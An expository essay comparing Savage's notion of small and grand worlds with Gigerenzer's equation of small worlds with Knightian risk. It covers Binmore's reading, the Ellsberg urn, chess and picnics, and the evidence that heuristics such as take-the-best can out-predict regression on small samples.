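# Gigerenzer's Ecological Rationality and Savage's Small Worlds

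## What Savage meant by small worlds and the grand world

Ecological rationality is an account of good judgment associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators. It concerns heuristics, which are rules for judging or choosing that deliberately ignore some of the available information. On this account, a heuristic is rational when it fits the structure of the environment in which a person uses it. It fits if it succeeds there, even if it breaks rules of logical consistency. The main rival view holds that a rational person assigns a utility to every outcome and a probability to every contingency, then picks the option with the highest average utility.

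The statistician Leonard Savage gave that rival its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). He also gave the later debate one of its key terms, "small world", by which he meant a decision problem described by a limited list of states and consequences, leaving out distinctions that a finer description would make. The grand world is the most detailed description of the person's situation, and every small world is a simplification of it. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, equates small worlds with situations of calculable risk, while Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, holds that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. Judging either reading requires some of the formal details of Savage's theory.

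### States, consequences and acts

Savage builds every decision problem from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", where "the world" means whatever object the person is concerned about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, which can involve money, health, the approval of friends or the will of God. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. Two acts that have the same consequence in every state count as one act.

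Savage's examples of worlds range from a single egg that may be rotten to the entire history of the universe. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, make a world of 2¹² = 4,096 states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use just two states, each standing for 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world. The smaller world comes from the larger by neglecting distinctions between states. Savage distinguishes this from dropping states that the person regards as virtually impossible. The brown-egg world still includes the possibility that several white eggs are bad, but groups it with many others.

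His standard illustration is an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth is still unbroken. The cook must break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequences in the table are Savage's, and the numbers in brackets are illustrative utilities used later in the example.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
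| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

The cook may not know what an act would lead to, even given the state of the egg. For example, the cook may not know whether one bad egg would ruin a six-egg omelette. Savage turns this doubt about consequences into a doubt about states by combining the egg's two conditions with the two possible answers to that question, which gives four states. He similarly builds later decisions into the acts, so that a series of decisions becomes a single choice of policy. "Break into bowl" becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and a separate act ends with the family at a restaurant.

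### Probabilities without statistics

The cook has not been told how often eggs go bad, and Savage's theory does not require that information. The theory starts from the person's preferences among acts, and its seven postulates define what makes those preferences consistent.

Savage's first postulate is that the person can rank any two acts, ties allowed, and that the rankings are transitive. The second comes from the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats would win, he should buy it now. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, those shared consequences don't affect which act is better. The next three postulates keep the ranking of consequences the same whichever event occurs, make the choice of which event to bet on independent of the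 size of the prize, and rule out a person who is indifferent to everything. The sixth is that the person can divide the world into pieces so small that changing the consequence on any one of them would not overturn a strict preference. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Probability enters through bets. Suppose a man holds a brown egg and a white one, and someone offers him a dollar if he picks one of them and it proves good. To remove any other interest he might have in the eggs, the experimenter will replace both with good ones afterwards. If he stakes the dollar on the brown egg, then the brown egg is, for him, at least as likely to be good. Comparisons with a coin turn such rankings into numbers. Say the cook would rather bet on "rotten" than on one named sequence of four tosses of a coin she considers fair, but would rather bet on a pair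 of named sequences than on "rotten". Her probability for a rotten egg then lies between 1/16 and 1/8, and longer sequences narrow the interval as far as one likes. (The sixth postulate does this work without assuming that the coin is fair.)

Savage derived utilities from a person's preferences among gambles, using a method he largely took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. The best consequence is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between some third consequence and a gamble with chance *p* of the best and 1 − *p* of the worst, the third consequence has utility *p*. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 0 to 10 would work as well.

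Savage proves that a person whose preferences satisfy the postulates ranks acts as if by a single formula. For an act *f* in a world with finitely many states *s*, it is

SEU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*f*(*s*)),

where P is the person's own probability and U the person's own utility. This is subjective expected utility. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different P's, and P covers events that will never have a frequency: one of Savage's examples is the chance that France becomes a monarchy within a decade. He doesn't offer the theory mainly as a description of how people behave. Its chief use, he writes, is "to police my own decisions for consistency".

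### A finer description that reverses the choice

Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.1 probability of being rotten and has the illustrative utilities in the table. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. Using the saucer has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing the egg away has one of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1, so the bowl is narrowly the best choice.

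Now suppose the cook remembers that guests may come. The chance is one half, whatever the condition of the egg, and having nothing to serve them would be worth −10. If nobody comes, a ruined omelette is still worth 0. For simplicity, assume that guests don't change the value of the other consequences. The world now has four states instead of two, and a ruined omelette is worth −5 on average. The expected value of using the bowl falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, while that of using the saucer stays at 8.8, so the saucer is now the better choice.

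The cook knew every probability throughout. The chance of a rotten egg was 0.1 in both calculations, and the chance of guests was always one half, even when she left it out. Only the level of detail changed. The reversal doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the saucer becomes a better choice than the bowl whenever the average value of a ruined omelette is below −2. The two-state table showed no sign of being too coarse, since the preferences in it were consistent and the arithmetic was right.

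A third description might reverse the choice again. How far, then, should the cook go on refining?

### The passage on page 16

Savage uses two proverbs to discuss how far ahead a person should plan. "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a complete policy in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for leaving decisions until they arise. He sees some truth in both, because planning ahead is right when it doesn't take too much time or effort, but countless decisions would take too much of both to settle in advance.

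He then takes the first proverb to its extreme. A person who followed it fully would survey every possible policy for the rest of life, in full detail and against every unknown state of the world, and choose one today. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything remotely like it, not because the person might regret the plan if things turned out unexpectedly. We cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, he writes, even when the states and acts are cut to "the narrowest reasonable limits".

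Quotations of the passage often stop about there, but the next paragraph changes its meaning. Savage says that "look before you leap", though preposterous at the extreme, remains the proper subject of the rest of the book, because crossing bridges when one comes to them means taking on fairly simple problems by "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that one can look before leaping there. The second proverb is therefore a way of making small worlds, and Savage does not present it as a rival method for problems outside them.

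Savage says he cannot state criteria for selecting small worlds. He suspects that no complete and sharp principles exist, because the selection may be a matter of judgment and experience. But he adds that everyone has much practice at making these selections and that people largely agree on them.

The remark about picnics doesn't quite fit the explanation that follows it. If a picnic can't be planned by the principle even within the narrowest reasonable limits, it isn't clear which small world a picnicker should use. An example a few pages later suggests an answer. A person on the way to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, and doesn't know whether the party will end up near water. Savage treats this as an ordinary problem for his theory, with consequences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends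 swim. On this reading, a complete plan of a picnic is out of reach, but a single purchase on the way there is an ordinary small world.

### When a small world agrees with the grand world

Savage returns to the choice of small worlds in section 5.5 of his book. In the idealized theory, a person makes only one decision in a lifetime, how to live, and each everyday decision is a fragment of it. Savage talks about this grand decision "tongue in cheek", but he needs it to say what a good fragment would look like.

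Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. In the natural description, each option has a certain consequence: Jones enjoys the sedan, the convertible or the money. But the convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets the long vacation in warm country that he hopes for. He would buy neither car if he expected illness in the family to drain his savings, and he would gladly buy one if he feared inflation. A consequence in the small world is therefore an act with uncertain results in the grand world, and its proper value is the expected utility of that act. The cook got this value wrong when she entered 0 for a ruined omelette, because the finer description gave −5.

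Savage shows that even if Jones makes no such mistake, and his preferences in the small world match his preferences in the grand world exactly, the small world may still yield the wrong probabilities. He calls a small world that satisfies all seven postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and reserves "microcosm" for one that also reproduces the probabilities and utilities of the grand world. He thinks most small worlds can be enlarged into pseudo-microcosms without great difficulty. The utilities in any pseudo-microcosm match those of the grand world, so only the probabilities can be wrong.

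An invented case shows how. Let Jones's grand-world probability of a sunny summer be one half, and let a convertible be worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one. A ticket that pays a convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. A ticket that pays one if it is rainy is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Anyone who treats "a convertible" as a single fixed prize, and reads Jones's probabilities off his bets as the theory directs, will conclude that he gives sunshine a probability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Jones has violated no postulate. (A coin that he can toss as often as he likes supplies the fine divisions the sixth one calls for.)

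In general, if *h* is the better prize and *g* the worse, the small-world probability of an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(*h* − *g* given B) / E(*h* − *g*),

where P and the expectations E belong to the grand world. Q equals P for every event only if the expected advantage of the better prize is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Numbered tickets drawn from a drum meet that condition for most people, because the number drawn has no bearing on their lives apart from the prize. Weather and convertibles do not. The distortion does no harm inside the small world, where Q and the utilities still rank Jones's tickets correctly. It would do harm if he carried the figure of 0.75 over to another decision, such as whether to insure a garden party against rain.

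Checking the condition requires knowledge of the grand world, which a small world is meant to make unnecessary. Savage thought there was little danger of being fooled, but he found no test that a person could apply in practice, and he called this "to say the least, ground for caution".

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction a generation earlier, for a different purpose, and the author index of Savage's book has no entry for him. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why firms in competitive markets earn profits. Ignorance of the future does not by itself explain profit, because a business that knows every possible outcome and its probability can spread the losses over many ventures and count them as a fixed cost, like rent. A shipper who reliably loses one crate in a hundred charges for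 the loss, and because competitors do the same, no profit remains.

Knight therefore reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. His main example is business judgments. The distinction depends on where probabilities come from, not on how detailed a description is.

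Knight also wrote that someone facing a single case in isolation has no reason to act differently under risk than under uncertainty. Such a person expresses an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then regards it like any other probability. This comes close to the personal probabilities on which Savage later built his theory, and Knight offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. In Knight's terms, a cook faces risk with an egg from a batch whose spoilage rate the seller has measured, and uncertainty with an egg from a stranger's basket. Savage's two-state table works for either egg, with the cook supplying her own probability for the second.

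## How Gigerenzer equates small worlds with risk

Gigerenzer treats Savage's small worlds and situations of known risk as the same thing. This reading rules out cases that are small worlds in Savage's sense but involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, such as that of a cook with a stranger's egg. Gigerenzer uses the reading to support an account of rationality drawn mainly from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

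### From Simon to Savage

Simon asked how people reason when the assumptions of standard economics do not hold. One of his answers was satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A homeowner who accepts the first offer above a price she chose in advance does not need a list of all possible offers or their probabilities. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors, and he called his approach bounded rationality. Gigerenzer (2024) writes in *The rationality wars* that some researchers then adopted the term to mean optimization under constraints and others to mean irrationality, and that he introduced "ecological rationality" in response.

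Ecological rationality applies to a rule and an environment together. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, illustrate this with the recognition heuristic, which says that if you recognize only one of two objects, you infer that it ranks higher. About 60% of a sample of Americans correctly answered that Detroit has more inhabitants than Milwaukee, compared with 80 to 90% of British or German respondents. Many of the Europeans had heard only of Detroit, and people tend to hear of large cities. The same rule does badly when the question is which disease is more common in Germany, because nearly everyone there has heard of cholera but almost nobody catches it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, accordingly describe the study of ecological rationality as finding out in which environments a strategy succeeds or fails, and why, a description that doesn't depend on Savage.

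In *Can we remain rational in the large world?*, the philosopher Marcin Gorazda (2021) argues that ecological rationality loses its normative force because we can call a strategy well adapted only in retrospect, and only for one environment that nobody fully understands. Gigerenzer does offer conditional norms, under which people ought to use a particular heuristic if their environment has certain properties. These norms still give advice, but they help only people who can tell whether their environment has those properties.

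Savage matters to the program because of its dispute with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who took the rules of logic, probability and consistent choice as the standard and counted departures from them as errors. If the founder of the theory had confined it to a narrow class of problems, departures elsewhere would need no justification. Binmore had already made a similar argument in his book *Rational Decisions* (2008). According to the book's summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, Savage thought it would be ridiculous to use his theory outside small worlds. Gigerenzer cites the book for the term "large worlds".

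Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) build a chapter, *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, on the distinction. It appeared in a volume that Binmore edited with the philosopher Samir Okasha. The chapter contrasts two manufacturers. One wants to use as little tin as possible for a can that holds 12 ounces of soup, and can prove by geometry that no other design uses less. The other is designing an aircraft's flight control system, whose operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for any such proof. Using methods suited to the can to draw conclusions about the aircraft is a danger that Brighton and Gigerenzer call "Savage's problem".

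They present this as close to Savage's own concern, but Savage contrasted two descriptions of the same situation, a coarse one (the small world) and a complete one (the grand world), whereas the can and the aircraft are different situations. Replacing "grand" with "large" turns a distinction between descriptions into a way of sorting problems, and most of the objections below result from that change.

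The can example also doesn't involve risk, since the designer needs no probabilities. Neth and Gigerenzer later distinguished between certainty, where logic is the right tool, risk, where probability theory is the right tool, and uncertainty, where people need heuristics. They wrote that Savage had limited probability theory to "predictable scenarios without surprises". Gigerenzer explicitly equated small worlds with risk in his 2019 paper, and in 2024 he still held that the theory is normative only where people know all future states and consequences for certain.

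### The argument from (S, C)

The 2019 argument has five steps.

1. A small world is a pair (S, C). S is an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive future states, C is the corresponding set of consequences, and the person knows both or could know them.
2. Savage named two activities to which his theory does not apply, playing chess and planning a picnic.
3. They fall outside for different reasons. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so nobody can list S and pick the best line of play. This is intractability. A picnic is ill-defined, because unexpected events can add states or consequences that nobody had considered.
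4. The picnic stands for what Binmore calls large worlds and Gigerenzer calls uncertainty. Its opposite is Knight's risk. Nobody can know a probability distribution without knowing the states it covers, so Gigerenzer treats risk and small worlds "as identical".
5. The axioms of rational choice therefore have normative force, if they have any, only in small worlds.

Gigerenzer adds that intractability and uncertainty are probably the norm. He cites a review of scheduling problems that classed 84% as intractable, 9% as tractable and the rest as undecided. He offers the last step as a conjecture consistent with "my reading of Savage", and remarks that Savage's prose is less clear than his axioms.

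### Binmore's argument from consistency

Binmore reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He points out that Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent with one another, but don't require the resulting probabilities to be accurate. It isn't obvious that consistency should always take priority. Physicists, for example, know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but keep both because each predicts well in its own domain.

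According to Binmore, Savage values consistency as a check on gut feelings. Binmore describes a person, Alice, who imagines each thing she might learn and asks what she would then believe. If her answers conflict, she adjusts them until they are consistent.

Suppose she gives a new shop a 0.5 chance of surviving its first year. She thinks a good and a bad first month are equally likely, and expects to put the chance of survival at 0.6 after a good month and 0.5 after a bad one. These average 0.55, which contradicts her initial 0.5. On reflection, she might decide that she had taken bad months too lightly, and lower her estimate after a bad month to 0.4. This takes a minute with one piece of news. But twenty pieces of yes-or-no news can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and she would have to consider her beliefs after each combination.

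Once Alice has finished adjusting her beliefs, a single set of starting probabilities summarizes them all, and when she updates by Bayes' rule, she is only looking up what she has already decided. If something happens that she never considered, she has no earlier decision to look up, and she may have good reason to rethink everything, including which states are possible. So Binmore holds that Savage's theory applies only where a person can examine every contingency beforehand.

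Binmore's account is also an interpretation. He says that Savage was referring to the process of adjustment when he wrote "utterly ridiculous", but the passage on page 16 is about surveying policies for a whole life and doesn't describe anyone revising beliefs. Savage's remark about policing his own decisions for consistency fits Binmore's account better. Binmore's reason for limiting Savage's theory to small worlds also doesn't involve known probabilities. Outside small worlds, Binmore wants a classification of large worlds with a decision theory suited to each, whereas Gigerenzer would use heuristics.

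### Known possibilities, unknown probabilities

Step 4 of Gigerenzer's argument holds in only one direction. Anyone who knows the probabilities must know the states, so every situation of risk is a small world. It doesn't follow that every small world is a situation of risk. Savage's theory doesn't require frequencies, and the usual example of a case without them is a horse race.

Equating small worlds with risk makes it hard to classify an urn devised by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone who bets on black knows every color that could come up and what each would pay. Binmore calls this "about as small as a world can get". But in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017) define a situation as uncertain if people do not know the options, the consequences or the probabilities,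 and they count only probabilities measurable by design or from long-run frequencies. The urn is uncertain by that definition, but if small worlds are the same as risk, it is also a case of risk.

Mousavi and Gigerenzer know that Savage introduced subjective probabilities to treat uncertainty by analogy with risk. They answer that unknown probabilities over known outcomes are only one aspect of uncertainty, and an untypical one in business. Gigerenzer equates small worlds with risk only "for the purpose of this article". The obvious repair is to let small worlds include cases like the urn, as Benk and Sokol (2026) do in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper on how people use advice from AI systems. They place both known probabilities and unknown but knowable ones inside small worlds, and reserve "uncertainty" for states and consequences that nobody knows or can know. They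 still hold that expected utility theory applies only to small worlds. This reading is closer to Savage, but it no longer equates small worlds with risk.

Binmore suggests another solution, which is that many of these urn experiments may put people in a large world. He thinks the crucial factor is whether participants suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. Most people in such experiments prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but Binmore and two colleagues found very little of this preference when they ran the test in a small-world setting. A participant who suspects a trick is considering states that the experimenter left off the list, so whether the urn is a small world depends on who is describing it.

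### Small as a level of detail

Gigerenzer accepts that a world's size depends on how it is described. Shortly before he treats small worlds as risk, he writes that people must describe states "at some limited level of detail, hence the qualifier small". But if smallness is a matter of detail, every situation has a small-world description. A picnicker can divide the afternoon into "it rains" and "it doesn't rain". These states are exclusive and exhaustive, so anything else that might happen, such as wasps, a flat tire or a quarrel, falls within one or the other.

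Researchers test heuristics on problems that are small in the same sense. One of Gigerenzer's favorite rules comes from managers who drop customers from their lists after nine months without a purchase. To test it, a researcher needs a small world with some customers, a fixed period and two outcomes, "bought again" and "did not". If all small worlds were situations of known risk, nobody would have tested the rule under uncertainty.

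Gigerenzer could reasonably reply that although "It doesn't rain" may cover everything that could happen on a dry afternoon, Savage's theory also needs a value for a dry picnic. That value is an average over wasps, flat tires and whatever else might happen, and the picnicker can't average over events that have never occurred to her. The researcher also writes down the two outcomes after seeing the records, whereas the manager had to decide before knowing whether a competitor would open next door.

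The reply is strong, but it changes where the boundary between small and large worlds lies. Omitted events that would change the value of a consequence are now the problem, and they can be overlooked even when the probabilities are known. For example, the cook knew the exact chance of a rotten egg but forgot about her guests.

### A boundary or a remedy

Gigerenzer's quotation of page 16 stops at the sentence about picnics and chess. He takes "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" to stand for situations in which (S, C) is not known or knowable. For Savage, the proverb describes a way of making small worlds. Gigerenzer also writes in 2024 that Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen, but Savage used that word for planning a whole life at once.

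The sentence about picnics and chess gives Gigerenzer some support, since it implies that cutting a problem down does not always make it manageable. Savage also doesn't explain how to choose a small world, or guarantee that the chosen one won't mislead.

This is a real limit, but it applies to the omelette as much as to the picnic. In both cases, the axioms apply within the description a person has chosen, and the theory can't establish whether that description is good enough. Someone who would rather pack a racket than a bathing suit, a bathing suit than a kite, and a kite than a racket is inconsistent, even when packing for a picnic. Gigerenzer needs a border between kinds of situation because he wants to deny the axioms any authority over picnics, but Savage only warns about descriptions.

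Gigerenzer also has an argument against the axioms that doesn't rely on Savage. He and two colleagues searched the literature for evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off. Among more than 100 studies of circular preferences like the packer's, they found none in which anyone had repeatedly exploited a person's preferences to make money. He grants that this doesn't prove inconsistency is harmless. If the finding holds up, it weakens the case for consistency inside small worlds as well, so their boundary matters less.

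### Why chess is a different case

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and which positions are won, lost or drawn, so they define the set S completely, even though nobody can write it out. Mousavi and Gigerenzer themselves call chess a well-defined game in which an optimal sequence of moves exists. Binmore says in a footnote that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". Gigerenzer and Binmore both restrict Savage's theory to small worlds, but only Binmore counts chess as one. His classification is hard to reconcile with his own argument, since no player can examine every contingency of a chess game beforehand.

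In step 3 of his argument, Gigerenzer recognizes that chess and the picnic fail for different reasons, but dividing situations only into risk and everything else obscures that difference. Four cases show what this division has to cover.

| Situation | Are the states and consequences specified? | Are the probabilities known by design or from frequencies? | Can anyone compute the best act? |
|---|---|---|---|
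| Roulette | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ellsberg's urn | Yes | No | Yes, given a personal probability |
| Chess | Yes, by the rules | Not needed for perfect play | No |
| A picnic in full detail | No | No | No |

The difference matters because the failures require different remedies. Gigerenzer describes a presidential candidate who wants the shortest tour of the 50 largest American cities, with about 3 × 10⁶² routes to choose from. She can use a heuristic, such as always going to the nearest city she hasn't visited. She can also measure the resulting tour, compare it with others, and buy more computing time to look for a shorter one. More computing time can't help a picnicker with an event that nobody has thought to include.

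Gigerenzer's best answer is that "ought" implies "can". A person who cannot find the optimal act, for whatever reason, needs another method, so telling her to optimize is pointless. This justifies using heuristics in chess, but it doesn't show that chess lacks a known (S, C) or that the best move is undefined.

One of Gigerenzer's examples of an intractable problem is tractable by his own definition. He calls a problem intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. His example is checking that a person can rank every pair of websites. This took 45 comparisons in 1992, when there were 10 sites, and would have taken on the order of 10¹⁸ in 2016, when there were more than a billion. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of sites, so the task is tractable, though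 too long for a human being to complete.

### Degrees of smallness

Gorazda places small and large worlds on a continuum rather than in two separate classes. He finds pure small worlds only in mathematics and in isolated settings that people have designed from scratch, such as lotteries. He considers financial markets large worlds, but smaller than many others. The closer an environment is to the small end, the better the classical rules of choice work in it.

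Mousavi and Gigerenzer accept half of this. Risk is clearly defined, they write, while uncertainty "comes in many shades", from predicting new data to the deep uncertainty of financial markets. This implies a sharp boundary between risk and uncertainty, but one of their own examples shows how hard that boundary is to locate. They list mortgage default among the events whose probability people can estimate by counting past cases. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis, which centered on mortgage defaults, as a warning against treating uncertainty as risk. The counts were accurate for the years they covered, but whether they still described a known risk in 2006 depended on how much the housing market had changed, which is a matter of degree.

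Smallness may also depend on the person. By Binmore's test, a world is small if the decision-maker can examine every contingency in advance, so tic-tac-toe is a small world for most adults but not for a four-year-old. This fits Simon's scissors analogy, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the person's abilities. It fits step 5 less well, because sorting situations into two groups, with lotteries in one and picnics in the other, could not then show where the axioms apply. A lottery with ten thousand kinds of ticket might be a large world for the buyer but a small one for the company that prints them.

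## Why ignoring information can improve prediction

A person who has listed every relevant state may still have to estimate probabilities from a small sample. A rule that ignores part of the sample can then predict better than one that uses all of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton based their 2009 case for heuristics on this statistical point, without citing Savage.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that, besides accuracy-effort trade-offs, there are less-is-more effects, in which more information or computation lowers accuracy even when it takes no extra time, effort or money. The trade-off is the usual defense of heuristics. Searching and calculating take time, so people accept somewhat less accurate answers to get them sooner. On that view, anyone with unlimited time and free access to information should use all of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that there is often a point beyond which more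 information does harm, not that accuracy always improves as information shrinks.

Heuristics are a compromise if they only save effort, because weighing all the evidence would still be ideal. But if they are more accurate, a person could make worse predictions by weighing all the evidence, even if doing so took no effort.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main examples are two rules for judging which of two objects has the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two cities has more people. Both rules use cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team. A cue is coded 1 if the answer points to a higher value on the criterion and 0 otherwise.

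Take-the-best has three parts.

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Decision rule: infer that the object with a 1 on that cue has the higher value.

The validity of a cue is

*v* = (number of correct inferences using the cue) / (number of possible inferences using the cue),

where an inference is possible only if the objects differ on the cue.

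Tallying counts the 1s across all cues and picks the object with more, guessing if there is a tie. It ignores differences in how informative the cues are, while take-the-best ignores every cue after the one that determines the choice. Neither rule adjusts for correlations between cues, so tallying counts two cues that nearly always agree as separate evidence. Multiple linear regression, the standard method for comparison, estimates a weight for each cue and takes the correlations into account.

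Gigerenzer and Brighton describe an artificial environment with three cues and eight objects.

| Object | Value | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cue differs in 16 of the 28 possible pairs. Cue 1 points to the right object in all 16, cue 2 in 12 and cue 3 in 10, so their validities are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.625. To compare E with D, take-the-best uses only cue 1 and correctly chooses E. Tallying wrongly chooses D because D has two 1s and E has only one. Over all 28 pairs, take-the-best makes no mistakes. Tallying is right in 21, wrong in one and guesses in six.

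Take-the-best succeeds because cue 1 adds 4 to an object's value, cue 2 adds 2 and cue 3 adds 1, so later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one. If each cue added 1, tallying would be the perfect rule. A linear model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 would get every pair right in the first case too, so take-the-best's success there isn't yet a less-is-more effect. Ignoring information can improve accuracy only when a person has to learn the weights or validities from a sample.

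### Bias, variance and sample size

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the advantage with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average estimate over all possible samples. Variance is how much the method's estimates change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a commuter wants to estimate how many minutes a new route saves her on average. The true average is 1 minute, and the saving varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. If she ignores her records and always guesses 0, her estimate has no variance but is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. If she uses the average of her recorded trips, her estimate has no bias, and its expected squared error is its variance, 3² divided by the number of trips. That is 2.25 after 4 trips and 0.56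 after 16. (Day-to-day variation would add 9 to either method's error in predicting tomorrow's saving.) Ignoring the records is therefore more accurate until she has 9 trips, when the two methods tie, and less accurate after that.

The result also depends on the true time saving being close to 0. If the new route saved 4 minutes, always guessing 0 would have a squared error of 16, and even four trips would give a far better estimate.

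A more complicated method can predict worse than a simpler one. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a location whose temperature follows a cubic curve over the year, added noise, and fitted curves to samples of 30 days. A quadratic curve has bias because it cannot match a cubic one. It still predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, which can match a cubic but overfitted by also following accidental bumps in each sample.

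Take-the-best has no advantage in bias over its rivals, since practically all of them can reproduce any pattern of choices that it can. So if it predicts better, it must have lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton expect this advantage mainly when observations are few or noisy.

The variance is low partly because a person can learn a single cue's direction from very few comparisons, as Şimşek and Buckmann showed in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015). If a cue is right 80% of the time, someone who has seen one informative comparison, in which both the cue and the criterion differ, will infer the right direction with probability 0.8. Her chance of deciding the next case correctly is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three such comparisons it is about 0.74, and the maximum is 0.8.

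### Tests on real data

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights could predict almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Those tests were uneven, because the researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but didn't do the same for equal weights. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by cross-validating both methods on 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. A typical task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate.

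On average, regression fitted the known data best but predicted new data worst. Take-the-best predicted best, with tallying in between. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced decision theorists, when asked beforehand, guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

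Two features of the design qualify this result. The figure of 2.4 covers only the cues used to make decisions. Take-the-best also needs the validities of the other cues to put them in order, so it is less frugal in learning than in use. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) explains that the researchers had also converted continuous measurements to 0 or 1 by splitting them at the median. The regression therefore had no information about how much larger than the median a house was, although it could have used that detail.

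Sample size has the effect the formula predicts. Parpart and colleagues reanalyzed one of the data sets, which has 22 houses and 10 cues to their prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after learning from 20 comparisons between houses, but worse after 100. They randomly split the comparisons rather than the houses, so the same house could appear in both training and testing. This made the test easier than predicting the prices of new houses.

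Regression is a fairly weak benchmark because it assumes that cues combine by addition. Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) tested take-the-best against stronger methods at comparing the populations of German cities. These were a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best matched or beat them all when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, and the complex methods did better with more.

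Brighton found a flaw in that test in 2006. Chater's group had scored each method on the whole data set, including the cases it had learned from, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton scored the methods only on new cases, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton write that his analysis of 20 data sets showed that this pattern was the rule. In *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, a reply to critics, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) cite both studies as evidence that heuristics can be more accurate than neural networks.

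Şimşek and Buckmann later ran a larger test, which gave a less dramatic result. They used 63 data sets and trained each method on half of the objects.

| Method | Mean accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes) | 74.7% |
| CART (a decision-tree program) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

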